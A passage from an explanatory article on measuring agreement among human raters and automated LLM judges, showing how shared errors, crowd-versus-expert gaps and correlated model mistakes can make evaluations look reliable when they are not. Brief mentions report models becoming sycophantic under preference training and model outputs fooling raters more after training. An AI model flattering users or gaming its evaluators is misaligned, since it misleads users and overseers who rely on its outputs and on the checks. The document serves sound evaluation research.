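It is hard to attribute this result to raters judging something other than factual accuracy, because they were asked whether the answer was factually incorrect and told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The raters also seem to have shared the error, since four people checked each answer and it counted as free of factual errors only if at least three of them found none.

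The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are an imperfect standard. They checked 300 answers in five styles, about 60 per style, so each percentage in the right-hand column comes from perhaps 6 to 15 errors. The exact gaps could easily differ in a larger sample, but the crowdworkers' figures come from all 1,500 answers and show the same effect of tone.

Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in an answer when the researchers had paired it with a different question, although this didn't make its claims any less true. The result resembles the halo effect in the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty.

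More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This figure is harder to interpret, because better answers may sound more assertive.

### Length, citations, formatting and flattery

Later work used much larger collections of votes. On Search Arena, a public website, users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and vote for the one they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes to estimate how length and citations affect a model's chance of winning. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, and lists the effect of length on votes at several such sites.

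The last column of the table shows the chance, implied by each coefficient, that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins, assuming that one unit on the scale is one standard deviation of the difference in length.

| Votes | Coefficient for length | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
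| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

Voters may be mistaking length for quality, or longer answers may contain more of what they want. The smaller effect for factual lookups fits the second explanation, since someone who wants a date or a name gains little from extra paragraphs.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the effect of length from that of content in 12,249 comparisons from SciArena. An answer was more likely to win if it had more content that the other answer lacked, while length itself had no significant effect. So the researchers who compared the answers seem to have valued what the longer ones contained. In a second dataset, with only 169 comparisons, length did have a large effect.

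Even the strongest effect in the table would barely raise agreement between raters. If two people each choose the longer answer 58% of the time and are otherwise independent, they agree on 51% of pairs, compared with 50% if length had no effect. But a developer who trains a model to win votes would have a reason to make its answers longer.

The evidence on citations points more clearly to a shared error. In Search Arena's analysis of user preferences, citations that supported the claim beside them had a coefficient of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for irrelevant citations. An irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim more credible, so users may have been counting citations without reading them. This is a correlation, however, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been better in other ways. The result comes from about 800 conversations, and a language model was used to classify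 the citations by relevance.

Other pools of raters don't share this habit. According to *SciArena*, researchers clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou and colleagues found that researchers liked answers with more citations slightly less. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of citations and rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation increase in the variety of sources.

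In Search Arena, only the user who asked the question votes on the answers, so agreement between voters can't be measured. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the pairs of answers, and the experts' judgments matched the users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues explicitly treat the votes as personal preferences, not as a guide to which answer is correct.

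Formatting seems to be mostly a matter of taste. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, raters often differed over it, with some preferring lists and others paragraphs, and such differences lower agreement. Formatting could still cause a shared error if neat headings made all the raters less likely to notice a false statement, but counting disagreements wouldn't detect this.

Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2023), who found that optimizing models for human preferences can make them less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning that they tell people what they want to hear. If raters prefer a reply that begins by praising the question, the label may simply record what they enjoy. But if the label is supposed to reflect accuracy, and raters prefer a reply because it confirms a false belief they all hold, they have made a shared error. A team could distinguish these cases by testing replies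 that flatter without affecting the facts separately from replies that endorse a mistake.

### Pools that agree with one another but not with experts

In *SummEval* (2020), five crowdworkers and three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Both groups had the same instructions and scored each summary separately for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Agreement was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts, so a team choosing raters by agreement alone would have chosen the crowdworkers.

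The experts then looked at one another's scores and reviewed their largest disagreements, which raised their agreement to 0.71. But the average crowd scores for the summaries had almost no correlation with the average expert scores.

Random error can't explain a correlation this low. If we treat the agreement figures as correlations between single raters, the average of five crowdworkers has a reliability of about 0.83, and the average of three experts has one of 0.68 even before their review. If both averages measured the same thing, they should correlate at about

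$$\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.68} \approx 0.75$$

The crowdworkers' scores varied in much the same way on all four properties. *SummEval* suggests that they may have let their overall impression of a summary influence every score. For relevance, they may also have had a different idea of what matters in a news story.

Taste has less influence on judgments of factual consistency, because the article either supports a statement or doesn't. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated agreement for each property separately. The experts agreed most on factual consistency (0.80), while agreement among the crowdworkers was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every property. Agreement between the two pools never exceeded 0.25. At least one pool must therefore have made many errors about factual consistency. The crowdworkers are more likely to have made them, since all three experts had written a paper or thesis on summarization.

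Translation shows a similar gap. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to reassess entries from a 2020 machine translation contest. For Chinese to English, crowdworkers in the contest had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation, and their overall ranking correlated negatively with the crowdworkers'.

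A deliberately paraphrased translation into German rose from last of ten in the contest to third. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier comparison across 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. People without training in translation may all overlook the same subtle faults.

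However, the crowdworkers in the Chinese contest compared each translation with an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so an accurate but free translation could look wrong to all of them. We also don't know how well they agreed with one another, because the contest collected fewer than one usable rating per passage on average.

The professionals' ranking has better support than their agreement alone suggests. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professionals of 0.58 for German and only 0.41 for Chinese. But Freitag and colleagues used two separate groups of professionals. One group gave scores from 0 to 6, the other marked and classified individual errors, and the two methods produced nearly the same rankings.

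Experts can also agree where ordinary readers don't, and here it is less clear that anyone is wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from top American writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short pieces of prose in the style of well-known authors. Each pair contained one piece by a trained writer and one by an AI model, and readers weren't told which was which. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others.

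The published odds ratios imply that trained readers chose the AI's piece about 27% of the time and general readers about 57% of the time. The general readers therefore leaned towards the AI's piece on average, even though their agreement with each other was low. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly lay people, gives more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, which would help explain such conflicting verdicts.

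Neither pool has to be mistaken, because "quality" can mean either what ordinary readers enjoy or craft as writers understand it. The trained readers' agreement is a poor guide to the first, and the general readers are the wrong pool for judging the second. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's complete works, both pools preferred the AI's writing. Trained readers chose it 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

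### Crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, so the two groups can be compared on the same AI outputs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), an expert was someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. Two raters who disagree leave no majority, so the expert label on half of the dataset depends on how the team breaks ties. Jha therefore focused on pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and did the same for MT-Bench, a smaller dataset in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts labelled the same answers.

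| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both pools unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

In MultiPref, 9.2% is about 265 pairs. If one answer in each of those pairs really is better, one of the two unanimous pools labeled that pair incorrectly. There are no reference answers to show which pool is wrong, and both can be right if the labels record taste.

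Jha attributes the gap to the choice of pool, but with only two raters per pool, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the pools didn't differ, and every rater independently chose the better answer 80% of the time. Both pools would then be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and they would choose opposite winners on 11% of those. One could test Jha's explanation by teaming each expert with a crowdworker and measuring how often the two mixed teams contradict each other when both are unanimous. If they did so as often as the original pools, the choice of pool would not be the cause.

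Despite these differences, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order, and so did the two pools in MT-Bench. A model's win rate in MultiPref averages its results over about 3,500 pairs. Switching pools turns some wins into losses and some losses into wins, and most of these changes cancel out. Win rates changed by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, while neighbouring models in the ranking were 0.8 to 11.1 points apart.

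A longer ranking has smaller gaps, so the same shifts are more likely to change it. Jha estimated the chance that at least one model would change places if the models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | More than 99.9% |

The real models weren't evenly spaced, and the two closest alone had a 38% chance of swapping places. The estimates for longer rankings also assume that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which is hard to check with six models.

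A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the labels on individual pairs are right. Differences cancel out only in averages, so they still matter when a team uses the labels one pair at a time, for example to check whether an automated judge chooses the same answers as people.

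## Automated judges checked against human agreement

Before a team replaces its raters with an automated judge, it usually has several people label a sample of outputs and takes the majority label on each. It then measures how often the judge matches that label and compares this rate with how often the people matched one another. If the two rates are close, the team concludes that the judge is about as good as a person.

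In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, each of 90 model responses had two annotators, who decided whether it broke a given rule. The automated judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and the combined labels of five experts. These values are within the range for pairs of experts, which the paper takes as support for using the judges at scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

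Some automated judges match people better than people match each other, although human agreement might seem to be a natural ceiling. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more than individual raters did, according to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026).

### A judge that shares the raters' blind spot

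Suppose that 80 of 100 programs work and 20 are faulty. Three raters all approve the same 12 faulty programs, and each wrongly rejects four working programs that the other two approve. Any two raters therefore agree on 92 programs. A majority vote corrects the wrong rejections but not the wrong approvals, so the majority label is right on 88 programs.

The team now tests two automated judges. Judge A approves the same 12 faulty programs as the raters, while Judge B rejects all 20 faulty programs. Each judge also rejects four working programs that nobody else rejects.

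| | Agreement with the majority label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 96% | 84% |
| Judge B | 84% | 96% |
| A perfect judge | 88% | 100% |

The team would choose Judge A, which scores above the human figure of 92%. Judge B scores below it because it loses a point whenever it is right and the raters are wrong. Even a perfect judge would score lower than a person on this measure. Correcting for chance still favors Judge A, whose kappa with the majority label is 0.78, compared with 0.43 for Judge B.

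*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for teams that know their raters' error rates. It assumes that, among outputs with the same correct label, the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors. In the example, the majority label rejects 40% of faulty programs. If the errors were independent, the majority label would also reject about 40% of the faulty programs that a judge approves. But neither judge approves anything that the majority rejects, so the corrected estimate is that neither approves any faulty programs. This is correct for Judge B, but Judge A approves 12 of the 20 faulty programs.

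A careful team might notice that something is wrong, because the correction also implies that Judge A approves 88 working programs when only 80 exist. If Judge A had wrongly rejected 12 or more working programs instead of four, the team would not have this warning.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

Judge A agrees with the human raters' majority label 96% of the time, while the raters agree with one another 92% of the time, even though the judge behaves exactly like a fourth rater. The two figures aren't comparable, because the majority label removes the individual slips that lower the raters' agreement with one another.

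He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. They did this on three software engineering benchmarks, where people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. On all three, the best automated judge from the original study scored below the human raters overall.

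If a team selects items because its raters disagreed, those raters are bound to agree poorly on them. Some of these automated judges had seemed to beat people on such items. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and selected code summaries on which the other raters disagreed, that person also seemed to beat the panel.

Holding out a rater keeps individual slips from skewing the comparison, but it does not correct for errors the raters share. In the example, a fourth rater with the same blind spot would still score 96%, and Judge B would still score 84%.

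The ceiling also depends on which people the team asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compares automated judges with two panels from SummEval, one of experts and one of crowdworkers. A judge built on a Qwen2.5 model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Between the smallest model and the largest, which was 64 times its size, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers stayed near zero. The experts' ratings also had a near-zero correlation with the crowdworkers'.

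A simple comparison of the sixteen systems that wrote the summaries would have raised doubts about the crowdworkers' ratings. Differences between systems accounted for 18–34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. Ratings like that are no use for comparing systems, however reliable they are. Passing this check wouldn't prove that ratings are right, because the systems also differed in how long their summaries were, and raters who simply liked long summaries would pass too.

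How closely automated judges agree with people also depends on the property they are rating. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, the models' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other, but for two more subjective properties it was only 58% and 66% as high.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

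The majority label can mislead even when no rater has made a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a rater finds more than one label reasonable, perhaps because the instructions are vague. Most labelling tasks force the rater to choose only one.

Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 40% choose "toxic" while 60% choose "not toxic". The 60% might all reject the label "toxic", or half of them might accept either label. In the first case 40% of raters find "toxic" reasonable, and in the second 70% do. A moderator who wants to hide whatever most people could reasonably call toxic would hide the comment only in the second case, but the raters' forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how many raters find a label reasonable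 unless the task specifies what to do when several labels seem reasonable, for example by offering "maybe".

One study compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh when they were checked against labels from raters who had to pick one option. When the models were checked against every label that raters would find reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

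However, the datasets contained only forced choices, not all the labels people found reasonable, so the researchers assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the wide range they had measured in the models, which for the fluency of summaries ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiment therefore shows that using forced choices can lead to picking the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. Finding out would take fairly little labeling, since in the simulations, collecting both forced choices and all reasonable labels for 100 items was almost enough.

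Asking raters for every reasonable label would not expose an error they all share. Raters who missed the bug in the date program would give "correct" as the only reasonable label.

### Agreement with labels that nobody has validated

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to criticise the usual practice of validating automated judges by their agreement with human raters. Early studies of automated judges relied mainly on this agreement, which is a form of convergent evidence. It supports the validity of a judge only if the human ratings are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of generated text often are not, because projects define their criteria inconsistently or not at all and give raters vague instructions.

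Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a dataset on which many teams validate judges, to illustrate the problem. The original raters received a definition of fluency, saw five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested judges against these scores. One gave the model its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third didn't define fluency at all. When judges and human raters get different instructions, their scores may correlate because of something other than fluency.

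There is also evidence that language models mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. People do this too, and if an automated judge and the human raters both score every criterion by overall impression, they may even agree more.

This argument is about missing evidence and doesn't show that the judges are inaccurate. Where reference answers exist, a team can test a judge against them directly, and some judges do very well.

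### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

Some teams use several models as judges, hoping they will make different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two judges each agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.8, close to the level of agreement between the annotators, but shared about two-thirds of their errors. The judges' disagreements were still useful, because people also disagreed more often about those answers.

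Kohli's panel of nine models came from seven companies. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of these, they all gave the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items, so about 9% of their unanimous labels were wrong.

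"Wrong" here means different from the majority label of 100 human annotators. Those annotators were sometimes almost evenly divided, and they could have been mistaken. But disputed human labels can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the models also shared errors on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed reference labels. On that set, the nine models were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

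Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.51 independent judges. They also tested three leading models on a smaller set of pairs, which allows a direct comparison:

| On the same 400 pairs | Ten judges from small open models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 |
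|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one judge | 63% | 92% |
| Average error correlation | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Effective number of judges | 3.75 | 1.41 |
| Majority vote right (ties count as wrong) | 60% | 93% |

The small models' errors were more independent partly because they made so many. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number to predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

The effective number can rise as a panel becomes less accurate. In a second dataset, the researchers reversed the reference labels of up to 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs where the judges most swayed by the order of the answers had picked the originally correct answer, so the reversal made those judges wrong. The majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs, but the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 because the new errors were concentrated in one group of judges, which made the panel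 look more varied.

Treating every vote as independent can also change a study's conclusion. For one type of question, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better answers. In 28% of the draws, the result was significant if they counted the ten judges' 1,000 votes separately but not if they counted the 100 pairs.

Models from different companies share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

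When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, the key tended to overrate models less accurate than the first, because it counted the mistakes they shared with that model as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it counted their right answers as mistakes where the first model was wrong. The raters in the example underrated Judge B for the same reason.

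### Comparing panels of models with simulated people

It would be useful to know whether people's errors are more independent than models' errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. They measured how far the distribution of the models' labels was from the distribution of the people's labels, then calculated how many labels drawn at random from the human distribution would come equally close.

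For an item on which people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels, the expected squared distance between one random human label and that split is

$$1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$$

With $m$ random labels, it falls to $0.54/m$. On the sentence pairs from Kohli's main dataset, the average for one human label was about 0.45. The 32 models together came within 0.197, which made them worth about 2.3 human labels, compared with 3.8 and 3.4 on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues also matched the panels by how varied the models' deviations were, which gave 4.2 to 6.5, so the number of human labels the models are worth depends on what they are supposed to replace.

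The "humans" in this comparison are simulated by drawing independently from the same distribution that serves as the target. The result therefore shows how well 32 models can stand in for a small random sample of these annotators. It can't show that people share fewer errors about the truth. If 95 of the 100 annotators chose the same wrong label, nearly every simulated person would choose it too and would count as close to the target, while a model with the right answer would count as far away.

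Kohli's human figure has the same limit. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but those ten were drawn at random from the hundred labels and then compared with the majority of the same hundred. A real comparison would need labels from identifiable people and reference answers from another source.

### Four judges and two clinicians

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether pooling the verdicts of four model judges from different companies brings them closer to those of experts. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in conversations about health. Four models then replied, and the judges decided whether each reply responded appropriately to the missing information, for example by asking a question. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without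 seeing the judges' verdicts.

The judges approved 66–84% of the 50 replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other approved 70%. The table shows the kappa between each clinician and several ways of using the judges.

| A reply passes if approved by | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four judges | 0.30 | 0.35 |
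| At least three of the four | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Requiring two or three approvals did worse than using Grok alone, and requiring all four was not clearly better. Voting cancels errors that point in different directions, but when these judges differed from the stricter clinician, they were mostly too lenient. Of the 31 replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician rejected eight and the other rejected five.

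Afrasyab calls the comparison of voting rules exploratory. It covered eight rules but only 50 replies to 33 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. For example, the interval for unanimous approval and the stricter clinician runs from 0.27 to 0.79.

The clinicians' own kappa was 0.47, so by the usual standard Grok would pass as a substitute for either of them. Since the clinicians often disagreed and the study had no other reference, it can't show whose verdicts were right. It does show that four models can all accept replies that a clinician would reject.

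### When a human label and a model label count as two

A human label and a model label are independent evidence if the rater's errors are independent of the judge's once the truth is fixed.

Suppose a rater approves 90% of working programs and 30% of faulty ones, while a judge approves 90% and 20%. Both approve 81% of working programs, as expected if their verdicts on those programs are independent. If half of all programs work, a program has an 82% chance of working given only the judge's approval. How much the rater's approval changes that chance depends on how many faulty programs they both approve.

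| Faulty programs that both approve | Chance that a program works if both approve it |
|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 93% |
| 18% (mostly the same bugs missed) | 82% |

In the second row, the team has paid for a human label that adds nothing to the judge's.

A team can make independence between the raters and the judge more likely by having raters decide before they see the judge's verdict, which can sway their labels. The team should also avoid tuning the judge on labels from the same rater pool, because the judge would learn the pool's mistakes. The rater and the judge should use different evidence, for example by having the rater read the code while the judge runs it. These precautions don't guarantee independence, because language models may pick up common misconceptions from the human writing they learn from.

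The team therefore has to measure how far the errors overlap, which requires an outside reference. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an outside reference is also needed when judges give scores. If every judge gives an answer 70 points, the answer may deserve 70, or it may deserve 50 and every judge overrated it by 20. The proof also applies to panels that include people.

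The reference can be wrong too. If it is 10 points too low for one answer, every judge's error on that answer will appear 10 points higher than it is, which looks just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two references solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges'. They measure one judge's errors against the first reference and another judge's errors against the second, then calculate the covariance. The references' errors drop out on average, leaving the error that the judges share. They consider this most credible when the two references work by different mechanisms, such as an exact automatic check and a separate model.

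## Tests that separate accurate agreement from shared error

Many teams can obtain a few hundred reference answers, which is enough to measure how often raters approve wrong outputs and whether different raters approve the same wrong outputs. A team with no reference answers can still change the outputs or the raters' working conditions and see whether the labels change.

### Known-answer items and planted errors

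Known-answer items are outputs that the team checks by a better method and then mixes into the raters' ordinary work. They can be unaltered outputs, or correct ones in which someone has planted an error, for example by deleting the rule for century years from a working date program.

The team should measure the false approval rate as well as accuracy on these items, because if 90% of them are correct, a rater who approves everything scores 90%. At least two raters should label every item so that the team can see how often both miss the same error.

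For example, two raters might check the same 200 faulty programs and each approve 60 of them. With independent errors, both would approve about 18. If both approve 48, their error correlation on faulty programs is

$$\varphi = \frac{0.24 - 0.30^2}{0.30 \times 0.70} \approx 0.71$$

Requiring two approvals then lowers the false approval rate from 30% to 24%. With independent raters it would fall to 9%.

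Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an automated judge's scores by moving 26 of them at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts first rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, and marked how much they agreed with each score. The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with the judge's correct scores 10% of the time. The 10% figure matters because a rater who disagreed with every score would also catch every planted error.

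The experts also caught bigger errors more often. They caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A team can therefore make its raters look more careful by planting bigger errors.

One of the videos contained a real error, in which the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The judge noticed it, but all 12 experts, working alone, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If each expert had an independent 44% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it about once in 1,000 cases. The planted errors could not have revealed this gap, because Dong and colleagues had excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video.

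After the experts saw the judge's comments, their agreement on the unaltered scores rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the reference scores came from one researcher who had also read the judge's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' earlier consensus, so the reference scores probably reflected some of the judge's opinions.

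Even a perfect result on known-answer items leaves some doubt about the raters' miss rate. Raters who miss 5% of errors will still catch 60 out of 60 about once in 20 attempts, since $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$. In general, $n$ trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of about $3/n$. The trials have to involve different errors, because 60 raters all catching the same bug shows only that this bug is easy to catch.

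### Correcting the approval rate

A team that knows its raters' error rates can estimate how many outputs are really correct. Suppose raters approve 80% of a model's programs. On known-answer items, they approve 95% of the right programs and 50% of the wrong ones. If $\theta$ is the share of programs that are correct, then

$$0.80 = 0.95\,\theta + 0.50\,(1 - \theta)$$

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.95 - 0.50} \approx 0.67$$

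Of 1,000 programs, about 667 are correct. The raters approve 633 of these and 167 of the 333 faulty ones, which makes 800.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way of choosing the known-answer items that makes the interval narrower.

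Correcting for a rater's errors can change a result considerably. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied collections of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. In part of one collection, a human annotator judged 41% of the official labels to be wrong. The estimate rose to 57% after Guo allowed for wrong labels that the annotator missed.

The correction gives the share of outputs that are right, but not which outputs those are. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an automated judge got 24 labels wrong, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

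The estimate becomes unstable when raters barely distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If they approve 95% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the overall approval rate shifts the result by ten points. The estimate is also unstable when there are too few known-answer items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative.

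Error rates measured on one model's outputs may also be wrong for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an automated judge mark answers to biology questions. The judge approved right answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points when Qwen 2.5 had written them, but by only 9 points when Gemma 3 had. In one comparison of the two models, using the same error rates for both led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

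Human raters' error rates can also change when the model changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the false approval rate for programs was 30% before the model's training and 48% afterwards. If the team in the example had measured a false approval rate of 30% on an older model, it would have estimated that 77% of the new programs were correct instead of 67%. It is safest to take known-answer items from the same model whose outputs the raters are labelling.

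### Changing what the raters share

Even without reference answers, a team can find out which labels depend on the raters' working conditions by having a second group label the same outputs with something changed. For example, the second group might have more time, a tool for running code, or no access to the model's explanation.

Suppose three raters unanimously approve 200 programs after spending ten minutes on each. A new panel of three gets two hours per program, and its majority rejects 30. Some labels would have changed just because different people gave them, so the team also needs another new panel that gets only ten minutes per program. If that panel rejects 6, about 24 of the 200 approvals seem to have depended on the time limit.

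This comparison doesn't prove that the later labels are right. A reversal is more convincing if the new panel can point to a date on which the program fails. More time can even make raters more confident in a model's wrong answers, as it did for some of Recchia and colleagues' participants as they researched them.

A team that changes the time limit and hides the explanation at the same time can't tell which change affected the labels. It needs four groups, one for each combination. Each group should have different raters, since people who have already approved a program may remember their verdict.

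For numerical scores, a generalizability study measures the effect of the rater pool. Take three pools with three raters each, all of whom score the same 100 outputs. The analysis of variance might give mean squares of 3.75 for outputs, 1.05 for the interaction between outputs and pools, and 0.45 for the remainder. The interaction's expected mean square is the remainder plus three times the output-by-pool variance, and the expected mean square for outputs adds nine times the variance that all pools share. So

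$$\sigma^2_{op} = \frac{1.05 - 0.45}{3} = 0.20 \qquad \sigma^2_o = \frac{3.75 - 1.05}{9} = 0.30$$

Two-fifths of the differences that one pool would report between outputs are specific to that pool. This estimate is rough because there are only three pools.

The study can't detect an error that all the pools share, so the pools should differ in what they know, not just in which company recruited them. A panel of historians might think to test the year 1900 when a second group of programmers would not.

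### Paired edits

A rater judging correctness should change the verdict when an edit makes a right answer wrong, and keep it when an edit changes only the style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven automated judges in both ways. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers took claims like "the method may improve performance in this basin" and wrote some versions that claimed more, for instance by replacing "this basin" with "all basins", and others that differed only in format, word order or formality.

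The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Both figures are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the others. The judges were also 12 percentage points better at noticing an increase in a claim's scope than an increase in how certain it sounded.

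Harmless edits can be hard to write. Three human annotators compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which was edited. They agreed that rewordings and format changes left the claim unchanged, but disagreed about longer versions. Some longer versions added phrases like "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't show. After a filter removed such phrases, one annotator still thought that more precise descriptions changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped both types of edit that added length.

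The method needs one change for human raters, who would notice the edit if they saw both versions. Each rater should see only one version, chosen at random, and the team should compare approval rates. It could take 100 right answers, make a wrong version of each, and have an editor polish the wording of both. The results might look like this:

| Share of raters who approve | Plain wording | Polished wording |
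|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answer | 35% | 60% |

These raters respond to correctness, since the error lowers approval by 45 percentage points when the wording is plain but by only 28 points when it is polished. Polishing raises approval of wrong answers from 35% to 60%, a much larger increase than for right answers.

Paired edits show only how raters react to the errors someone wrote for the test. An editor may also accidentally obscure an error while polishing the sentence around it, so a second person should check that the error is still there.

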